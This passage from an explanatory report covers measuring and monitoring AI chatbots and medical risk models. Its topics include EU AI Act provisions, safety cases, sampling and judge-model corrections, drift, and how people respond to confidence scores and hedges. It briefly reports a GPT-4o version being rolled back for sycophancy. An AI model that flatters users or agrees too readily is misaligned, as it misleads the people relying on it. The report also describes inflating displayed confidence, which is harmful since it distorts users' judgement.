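The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for numerical thresholds, but it doesn't supply numbers that a hospital or charity could use. In the European Commission's published text, *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to identify hazards and reduce the remaining risk from each to an acceptable level. Providers must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and they must choose both themselves. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level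 of accuracy, which *Recital 74* says depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

Under Article 13 of the Act, the instructions for users must also state how accurate the system is, how the provider measured this and what could affect it. Where appropriate, they must give results for particular groups and explain how to interpret the output, which could include how to read a confidence score. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to override or stop it and to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking.

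None of these provisions mentions calibration or grounding, and none sets a number. They also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation on EUR-Lex postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as decisions about jobs or public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

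The numbers may eventually come from technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding part of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. CEN's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment in May. Work on the accuracy standard began only in August, according to the project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so providers may have to choose their own metrics for some time.

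Guidance elsewhere has been similarly general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary profile on generative AI in July 2024. It lists confabulation as a risk and suggests that organizations verify sources and citations before and after release, but it sets no pass mark for calibration or grounding. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators jointly issued ten principles for machine learning. These call for testing in clinically relevant conditions and for attention to how well the person and the AI perform together, but they don't set a numerical threshold either.

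General laws set no figure, which is probably sensible. A maximum ECE of 0.05, for example, would be too strict for some uses and far too lax for others. But without a figure, the provider has to justify its own thresholds.

### How a safety case uses the evidence

In many industries, this justification takes the form of a safety case. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after disasters of their own. The idea was that a regulator sets the goals and the operator, who knows the technology better, shows how it meets them.

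*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For the dose assistant, the main claim would be that it is acceptably safe on the wards that will use it. That depends on several smaller claims:

- At most 1 in 730 released doses is dangerous.
- Nurses catch nine out of ten dangerous doses.
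- Pharmacists have time for all the cases that the assistant refers to them.
- The test cases resemble the patients the assistant will see.

The test of 2,200 doses is evidence for only the first of these claims. A calibration score from the model's developer would be weaker evidence for it, because the score comes from different questions and probably a different prompt. The remaining claims are about the hospital, so no test of the model can support them.

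When there are no agreed right answers to test a system against, the argument is often that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. The hospital could compare the assistant's dangerous errors with those that doctors make without it. This is reasonable, but it depends on how good the old system was, which often nobody has measured.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer, and that organizations adopt them largely because they seem sensible. Safety cases can also turn into paperwork, as the review of the loss of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, over Afghanistan in 2006 showed. But they do give reviewers a place to look for weak assumptions. In the dose assistant's case, a reviewer should ask when the hospital measured that nurses catch nine out of ten dangerous doses. If it did so before introducing the assistant,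 it should measure again, since nurses may check less carefully once nearly every dose they see is right.

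## Checking a system after release

A test before release covers the system, its users and the rules as they were at the time. Checking whether the results still hold after release is harder than the original test. The charity knew the right answers to its 1,000 test questions, but it has no answer key for the questions users send each day. Outcomes can eventually supply some of the missing answers, but a prediction of ten-year heart risk takes ten years to check, and if the chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she can claim a benefit, she may not find out until the benefits office turns her down. The questions also change, for example when a new law leads thousands of people to ask the chatbot about something the test did not cover.

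The vendor may change the model too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes ChatGPT as several models behind a router, which picks one for each question. OpenAI keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models, so the same question could go to a different model next month. The card also mentions that OpenAI rolled back a new version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

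### Sampling and labelling live answers

The operator first needs to log each answer with its question, prompt, retrieved passages, model version and settings, stated confidence and date. An incomplete log of passages made Fischer and colleagues' research assistant look far less faithful than it was. Arora and colleagues warn that software can treat an unrecorded field as empty, so passages that were retrieved but not logged are counted as never retrieved. Their library also attaches a fingerprint to each result, a code computed from the model version, data, judge and settings. If the fingerprint changes from one month to the next, a change in the score may come from the set-up, though results can also differ when the fingerprints match.

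People then label a random sample of the logged answers. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, they need about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

answers. If about 2% of the chatbot's answers are ungrounded and the charity wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0001, or about 750. Such a sample would contain about 15 ungrounded answers. The formula is an approximation, and a more careful calculation for 15 out of 750 gives a range of 1.2% to 3.3%. Halving the margin to half a point would take four times as many labels, about 3,000.

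A random sample of 750 answers may still contain too few of the cases that matter most. If 10% of answers go to southern users, the sample will include about 75 such answers. If 2% of the answers to southern users are ungrounded, there is a 22% chance that the sample will include none of the ungrounded ones. The charity should therefore sample southern answers more heavily, along with others where a mistake would do serious harm, such as those about appeal deadlines.

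It then has to weight the results by each group's share of users. Suppose it labels 400 northern and 400 southern answers and finds that 4 and 44 are ungrounded. The unweighted rate is 48 out of 800, or 6%, but this gives southern users five times their real share. Weighting by the real shares of 90% and 10% gives a rate for all users of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%. The 11% rate for southern users is the more important finding, and a random sample of 750 would have measured it much less precisely, because only about 75 of its answers would be southern.

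### Correcting a judge model's errors

Labelling hundreds of answers a month is expensive, so operators often have a judge model score everything and people check a part of its work. The labelled part gives two figures. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it clears. The flagged answers are a mixture of bad ones it caught and good ones it flagged by mistake:

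flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

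If the judge flags 6% of answers, catches 80% of bad ones and clears 96% of good ones, the true rate of bad answers is (0.06 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.76, or about 2.6%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 263 are bad, and the judge flags 210 of them. It also flags about 390 of the 9,737 good ones, so nearly two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. Reporting the flagged share as the error rate would more than double the true figure.

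The corrected rate is also uncertain, because the charity has to estimate the judge's error rates too. If people labelled 500 good answers and the judge cleared 480 of them, the specificity is 96%, give or take 1.7 points. Across that range, the formula gives a true rate anywhere from 0.4% to 4.8%. Labelling 750 random answers and ignoring the judge would have given a more precise estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the effect of mistakes in the judge's measured error rates grows in proportion to 1/J, where J is the denominator of the formula (0.76 here). For a weak judge with a J of 0.2, a one-point mistake in specificity would move the estimate by about five points.

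When bad answers are rare, it may be better to use the judge to choose which answers people label. If the judge flags 6% of answers, the charity might label 200 of those and find 70 bad, then label 500 unflagged answers and find 3 bad. Weighting the two rates by each group's share of all answers, as for northern and southern users, gives an estimate of 0.06 × 35% + 0.94 × 0.6% = 2.7%. The margin is roughly 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 points for 700 answers chosen at random, and the calculation does not require the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

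*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also warns against measuring the judge's error rates on one model and applying them to another. A vendor's update creates this problem. For example, the new model might be no worse than the old one, with 2.6% of its answers ungrounded, but add more friendly remarks, so that the judge clears only 94% of good answers. The flagged share would then rise from 6% to 8%. With the old error rates, the formula would give 5.2%, and the charity would think the update had doubled the rate of bad answers. The charity therefore needs fresh labels after every update. The judge may also be less accurate on one country's answers, so the charity should check the error rates separately for each group.

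### Detecting drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes or the system that means earlier measurements no longer apply. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects examples of medical risk models that lost their calibration when tested on new patients. Similar changes can happen within one hospital.

- A model of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, came from a study of the general population and underestimated the risk for stroke patients at a teaching hospital.
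- A model of heart and metabolic disease, based on data from 1989 to 2005, overestimated risk in a later study, probably in part because more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs.
- A model of prostate cancer underestimated risk after doctors began taking twelve tissue samples per biopsy instead of six. Pathologists had also changed how they graded the samples.

Calibration can drift when the mix of users changes, even if the model stays the same. In the charity's test, 500 of the chatbot's 600 most confident answers went to northern users, and 92% of those were right. The other 100 went to southern users, and 50% of those were right. The charity corrected the stated confidence for all 600 answers to 85%, their average accuracy. If southern users later receive half of the chatbot's most confident answers, accuracy falls to 71%, but the stated confidence remains 85%.

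To detect this, the charity can have people who know the rules mark 200 of these answers each month. If the confidence is still right, about 170 will be correct, and in 19 months out of 20 the number will be between roughly 160 and 180. At 71% accuracy, the expected number is 142, far outside that range. But if the charity checks five groups of users every month and raises an alarm whenever a result falls outside the range, it will get about three false alarms a year. It could instead act only on results below 155, which would almost never happen by chance, but then a drop in accuracy to 80% would set off the alarm in only about one month in six. Adding up the shortfalls from month to month would catch a small but lasting drop sooner.

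The charity can track some warning signs without labels, such as how many questions come from each country, how often the chatbot abstains and how its confidence levels are distributed. In the example, the number of questions from each country would reveal the change, but the distribution of confidence would stay the same.

Asking the chatbot the same set of questions every day also helps. If its answers get worse, the system has probably changed. If they stay the same while accuracy on live questions falls, it is more likely that users are asking different questions. The answer key has to be kept up to date. Otherwise, when the southern government raises the savings limit, a chatbot that gives the new figure will appear to have become worse.

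### When good advice makes predictions wrong

A medical risk model can also lose calibration because doctors act on its predictions and prevent some of the harm it predicted. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk of a heart attack for 1,000 patients who have not been getting preventive treatment. Doctors then start giving a drug that halves the risk to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%. Of the 1,000 patients, 100 have a heart attack instead of 200, so the predicted risk of 20% is now twice the observed rate.

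Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general version of this. They consider a model that is calibrated on past data and that leads doctors to treat some types of patient and not others. It stays calibrated after release if and only if, for every type of patient x,

π₀(x) = π₁(x) or P(Y₁ = 1 | x) = P(Y₀ = 1 | x)

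Here π₀ and π₁ are the treatment decisions before and after the model's release, and Y₁ and Y₀ are the outcomes with and without treatment. In other words, either the decision did not change or it changed where treatment makes no difference. If the model is calibrated both before and after release, its prediction for each type of patient equals both the old outcome rate and the new one. The two rates are therefore the same, and the model has not improved anyone's outcome by changing their treatment.

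The proof covers a simple setting with two types of patient, in which doctors used to treat either everybody or nobody. With many types of patient who share the same predicted risk, benefits to some could cancel out harm to others and leave the model calibrated. A calibrated model might also be useful for purposes other than treatment, such as planning how many beds a ward needs. The theorem concerns predictions of outcomes that the advice can change. The benefits chatbot's confidence is about whether its answer is right, and believing the chatbot cannot change the savings limit, so the charity should still expect good calibration after release.

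Discrimination can mislead just as badly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model of six-month survival and treats only the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited. These patients die sooner, which fits the model's predictions, so the model's AUROC, a measure of discrimination, goes up.

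The table compares the two cases using invented numbers for 1,000 patients of each type. In the radiotherapy case, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumors are assumed to survive six months with or without treatment.

| | Heart drug | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Treated before the model | Nobody | Everybody |
| Treated with the model | Patients at high risk | Patients with slow-growing tumors |
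| Prediction for the group whose treatment changes | 20% have a heart attack | 40% survive six months |
| What happens to that group after release | 10% have a heart attack | 20% survive six months |
| AUROC before and after | 0.67, then 0.59 | 0.60, then 0.71 |
| Effect on patients | 100 fewer heart attacks | 200 fewer survivors |

Calibration gets worse in both cases, and AUROC improves only in the case where patients die. An operator who relied on AUROC would withdraw the helpful model and keep the harmful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their simple setting, an operator can tell from a change in AUROC whether the model helped or harmed, but only if the operator also knows whether doctors used to treat everybody or nobody and whether the model predicts a good or a bad outcome.

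They recommend monitoring how treatment decisions and patients' outcomes change. Comparing outcomes before and after release is a start, but other changes, such as a new drug or a milder winter, may also affect them. The best evidence comes from a cluster-randomized trial, in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, get access to the model. If that is impossible, a smaller clinical study may be the next best option. They also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring focuses mostly on predictive performance.

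### Finding the cause before recalibrating

In the heart drug example, adjusting the predictions to correct the miscalibration would undo the drug's benefit. Suppose the hospital noticed that only 10% of high-risk patients now have heart attacks and lowered the prediction from 20% to 10%. The new prediction would be below the 15% treatment threshold, so the next 1,000 high-risk patients would not get the drug, and 200 of them would have heart attacks.

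Swaminathan and colleagues call this reflexive recalibration, meaning any mathematical adjustment that someone makes in response to miscalibration without considering its cause. They give an example in which Hospital A develops a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital B finds that the model is miscalibrated for its own patients and recalibrates it. The cause is that the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumors differently. Which version is better depends on facts that the calibration data do not contain:

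| How pathologists work | Better version |
|---|---|
| A's method is typical and B's is unusual | The original, in most hospitals |
| B's method is typical and A's is unusual | The recalibrated one, in most hospitals |
| Both methods are common | Whichever matches the hospital's method |
| Three methods are common | One of three versions, including a new one for the third method |
| A's method is typical and B is about to adopt it | The original, even at B |

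In the last case, Hospital B's data support a correction that will be wrong as soon as its pathologists change their method. Swaminathan and colleagues judge that adopting the recalibrated model without asking why recalibration was needed would probably cause outright harm in the first and last cases and give suboptimal results in the third and fourth.

They also criticize the common advice to recalibrate for "local needs", because nobody has settled how local that should be. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so most could not collect enough cases to validate their own sepsis model. Knowing why a model fails avoids some of this work. If a model is wrong wherever pathologists use a certain method, any hospital can check whether its own pathologists use that method without running a new study.

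Finding the cause takes expertise and data that a hospital may lack. Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that even a partial explanation helps. They do not oppose recalibration once someone has looked into the cause. To protect patients in the meantime, a hospital could stop using the score for the affected decisions or have a clinician review them.

The repair the charity needs depends on the cause of the problem. When the share of southern users grew and accuracy fell to 71%, lowering the stated confidence from 85% to 71% would have corrected the average. But the new figure would have been 21 points too low for northern users and 21 points too high for southern ones, and the chatbot would still have been wrong for half of the southern users. Better southern leaflets, or a separate correction for each country, would have addressed the actual problem. The charity would have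 needed a new leaflet if a change in the savings limit had caused the drop, or a new test if a vendor's update had caused it.

### Error rates on real traffic

Developers of widely used chatbots can see far more live questions than any outside evaluator, but a published "hallucination rate" may come from a very different set of questions. In August 2025, OpenAI published results for prompts that were representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could search the web, and a judge model with web access looked for factual errors in their answers. These figures come from a chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*:

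| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5's thinking model replaced o3, and its main model replaced GPT-4o. The last column is useful because a model can avoid errors by making fewer claims. Both new models made slightly fewer correct claims per answer than the ones they replaced, but their errors fell by much more.

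The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates themselves. People who independently assessed the claims agreed with the judge only 75% of the time. OpenAI found that in the disagreements the judge tended to catch real errors that the people had missed, so some of the 25% reflects human mistakes. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of claims leaves a lot of doubt about an error rate of 4.5%. The figures also don't show which errors mattered to users or how confident the answers sounded.

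OpenAI also measured sycophancy on live traffic. In early tests, it gave some users the new model and scored a random sample of responses. Sycophancy was 69% lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paying users. In an offline test, which used a fixed set of messages designed to resemble live ones, the sycophancy score had fallen by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. The similar results give some reason to trust the offline test.

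OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the model on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. The test measures how often Astra makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates will be much higher than in normal use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, has a section with the same title as the one that reports this test.

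Flagged conversations are useful for checking whether a known problem has gone away, but they cannot supply an overall error rate. They also tend to make a new model look better than it is. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but not the same questions, and a developer tests them only on the questions the older model got wrong, the newer model will look much better although it is no more accurate. The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra has this bias to the extent that the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, and a southern user who gets an answer that matches the northern leaflet will probably not flag it.

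### Monitoring from outside

People outside the AI companies can't see the logs, but they can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and publish the results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began doing this in 2026. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) had asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several repeated misinformation, even after Full Fact had published articles about the claims.

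For the first report of its benchmark, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, while others concerned contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People scored the answers on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly.
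- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot expresses uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and when the wording of the question changes.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

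The chatbots gave reliable answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the main false claims behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, which can affect people's rights and benefits. Several of these real products also made the benefits chatbot's mistake of giving one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different rules.

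Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but they cover only 22 questions. This design is good for finding answers that change or go out of date. It is much less useful for estimating how often a chatbot is wrong in general. The criteria also reward a chatbot for expressing uncertainty but do not test its calibration.

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran a broader study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news, in 14 languages, from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news, whatever the language, country or product. Broadcasters have an interest in how AI companies use their work, but the study's size makes it unlikely that the problem was confined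 to one market.

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* includes a promise to publish the project's results in full. Others could then check the scoring, but developers could also improve their models on the published questions without improving them elsewhere. The charity could use the same method on its own chatbot with a private set of questions, including several whose answers differ between the two countries and several whose answers have recently changed.

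## What people do with confidence scores and citations

Correcting the benefits chatbot's stated confidence from 95% to 85% protects nobody if users treat both numbers the same way. Experiments have had mixed results on whether confidence scores and citations change what people do.

### Calibrated scores and the decisions that follow

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) used two tasks. In the first, people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a predicted chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the second, they played bank officers and rated how likely they were to approve a loan. They then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the real outcome after each one.

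The researchers compared five versions of the score, with 30 people per version in the rain task and 35 in the loan task. The first was a neural network's raw score, and the second was that score corrected with isotonic regression. The third and fourth were these two scores adjusted for how people perceive probabilities. The fifth paired similar adjusted numbers with random outcomes, as a check.

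The adjustment comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge risks. It holds that people treat a probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With a probability-weighting parameter of γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%. The system should therefore display 90% to convey a 79% chance of rain.

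Isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 in the rain task and from 0.064 to 0.006 in the loan task, but people's ratings correlated about as closely with the calibrated scores as with the uncalibrated ones. The correlation was significantly higher in both tasks when the scores were also adjusted for perception after calibration. People's reported trust in the system did not differ significantly among the four versions with real outcomes.

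This is weaker evidence against calibration than it seems. If recalibration lowered every score by ten points and everyone canceled less often as a result, the correlation would stay the same. The adjustment instead pushes scores towards 0% and 100%, and a wider spread alone can raise a correlation. The study also measured whether people followed the predictions, not whether they canceled on the right days.

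The adjusted numbers are also no longer calibrated as stated. On days with a displayed 90% chance of rain, it would rain only about 79% of the time. Anyone who kept a record would find the system overconfident, and a hospital that applied a treatment threshold to such numbers would treat the wrong patients.

### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Following a system more closely is an improvement only when the system is right. Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it. Many of the recent ones have people answer first, then see the advice and answer again, which allows two measures:

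relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

Suppose a volunteer at the charity answers each question before seeing the chatbot's reply. In 40 cases the volunteer is wrong and the chatbot is right, and the volunteer switches to the chatbot's answer in 36 of them, for a relative AI reliance of 0.90. In 20 cases the volunteer is right and the chatbot is wrong, and the volunteer keeps the original answer in only 5, for a relative self-reliance of 0.25. Switching corrects 36 errors and introduces 15, so the volunteer ends up with more correct answers but would be a poor safeguard against the chatbot's mistakes.

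The review found mixed results for attempts to improve how people rely on AI advice. Designs that make people think before accepting advice tended to help. The review lists showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect, based on one study. Twenty of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise, so the results may not predict how pharmacists or benefits advisers would behave.

### Learning to discount a miscalibrated score

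People may be able to correct a miscalibrated score themselves. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched colored dots on a screen, saw an AI's judgment of which color had the most, and decided whether the AI was right. Each color had the same number of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Each person made 50 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

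| The AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 decisions | Last 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (high when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with the overconfident AI did as well as those with the standard one. Li and Steyvers model the learning with a rule that has the same form as Platt scaling:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

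Here b is general trust in the AI and w is sensitivity to its confidence, and both change a little after each result. People shown reversed confidence have to learn a negative w, which is hard because they start out assuming that higher confidence is better. In that group 44% of people failed to learn it, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

The experiment made learning unusually easy, so it doesn't show that developers can worry less about calibration in real use. The AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99 by the published settings, while the benefits chatbot's AUROC is 0.63. Feedback was also immediate and certain, whereas users like the woman in the south would get it late, if at all. An adviser who checks dozens of the chatbot's answers a week could still learn how it tends to behave, at least until the vendor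 updates the model.

### When overstated confidence helps

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that a miscalibrated confidence score can be better than a calibrated one. People answered 32 questions, each with two possible answers, in one of four tasks: dating paintings, recognizing cities, spotting sarcasm or guessing incomes from census data. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw advice on the same slider and could then move their mark. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants. It was about 80% accurate and roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

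People changed their response only about half of the time. Between 49 and 79 people did each task, and their accuracy rose after the advice but stayed below 80% in all four:

| Task | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 73.6% |

The researchers used these data to predict how people respond to advice, then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make people's final answers most accurate. The best change overstated the advice's confidence, and it improved new participants' final performance when the researchers tested it.

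Inflating the displayed confidence makes sense for people who underuse good advice, because it makes them follow the advice more often. It would probably harm people who already accept too much advice. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, and Li and Steyvers' results suggest that with feedback they would learn to discount the inflated numbers. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use.

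### How people read hedges

Most chatbot users see words instead of a confidence score. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and judge how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People's judgments based on the models' ordinary explanations had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60, and on the multiple-choice questions people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

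The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People had less confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgments were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

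Wording can have a very large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's", 88% after "I'm sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be chance.

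A hedge is of limited use if it lowers reliance on right and wrong answers alike. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the questions right. For two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers included a hedge.

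| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance of right answers by about 12 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 15, which improves accuracy when half of the answers are wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, each hedge would lower accuracy by about nine percentage points on average.

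The people without AI did best, but that result also depends on how often the system was wrong. Compared with them, people who saw unhedged answers did 10.6 points better when the AI was right and 31.7 points worse when it was wrong. At those rates, access to the AI helps on average once it is right more than about 75% of the time, though people might treat a more accurate system differently.

### Where the hedge goes

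In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared hedges that rely on knowing the right answer to hedges a real system could produce. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece to an AI they cannot see, which then picks a piece and places it. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves, about 36% of which were right, and asked whether they would accept each one. All versions except the first and last included a precise description of the chosen piece.

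| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges where the model's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

When hedges appeared on all the wrong moves and no others, they helped people almost as much as seeing the board. When the model's own uncertainty determined which moves were hedged, the hedges carried almost no information, because 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. People accepted 49% of the right moves that were hedged, compared with 87% when the same moves had no hedge. They accepted wrong moves without a hedge slightly more often than when they had the description alone, perhaps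 because they took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

The overall difference between the self-hedging AI and the plain description was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether those hedges did net harm. They clearly helped much less than the well-targeted ones. This gives the charity a reason to check whether warnings would distinguish the chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones before adding them.

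### Explanations

An explanation could help people judge an answer by giving them something to check. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first tested this on visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. The 27 participants were 37.0% accurate on their own, 49.8% accurate after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% accurate after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

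In a second study, 100 people in five groups attempted similar puzzles. The group without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, and did not differ significantly from one another. One saw only the AI's answer, while the others also saw an explanation, a heatmap or a probability for each option.

The third study used questions from a law school admission test, with 80 people in four groups and an AI that was right on six questions out of ten. This time the explanations mattered:

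| What people saw | Accuracy | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

One possible reason is that readers can compare a verbal argument with the question line by line, which is harder to do with a description of a visual pattern. But the two tasks also used different AI models, and each group had only 20 people. Even with the best explanations, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

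### Whether people open citations

Many readers don't use the linked sources that would let them check an AI answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, every AI answer came with links, and people clicked on at least one for 31% to 35% of the answers, depending on the group. Yet they reported basing their own answer on reading the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some of this gap may come from people who read only the titles. One participant wrote that they assumed an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. Hedges did not significantly change how often people clicked, but first-person hedges led more people to report doing their own web search.

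If a third of readers open the source and all of that third notice when it doesn't support the answer, the other two-thirds still miss the error. When the AI gave a wrong answer with links and did not hedge, people still gave that answer about 67% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without AI. The experiment had no version without links, so it cannot show whether links made the wrong answers more convincing.

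A trivia tournament offers some evidence that quotations affect which AI explanations people trust. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) recorded 23 experienced players working with 16 AI systems over 24 matches. Teams gave an initial answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, then decided on a final answer. Quotations and words shared with the question were among the best predictors of which explanation a team would trust, but the best predictors of whether the AI was right were its understanding of the question and the coherence of its reasoning. The only feature that ranked highly for both was whether the explanation rested on specific evidence in the question.

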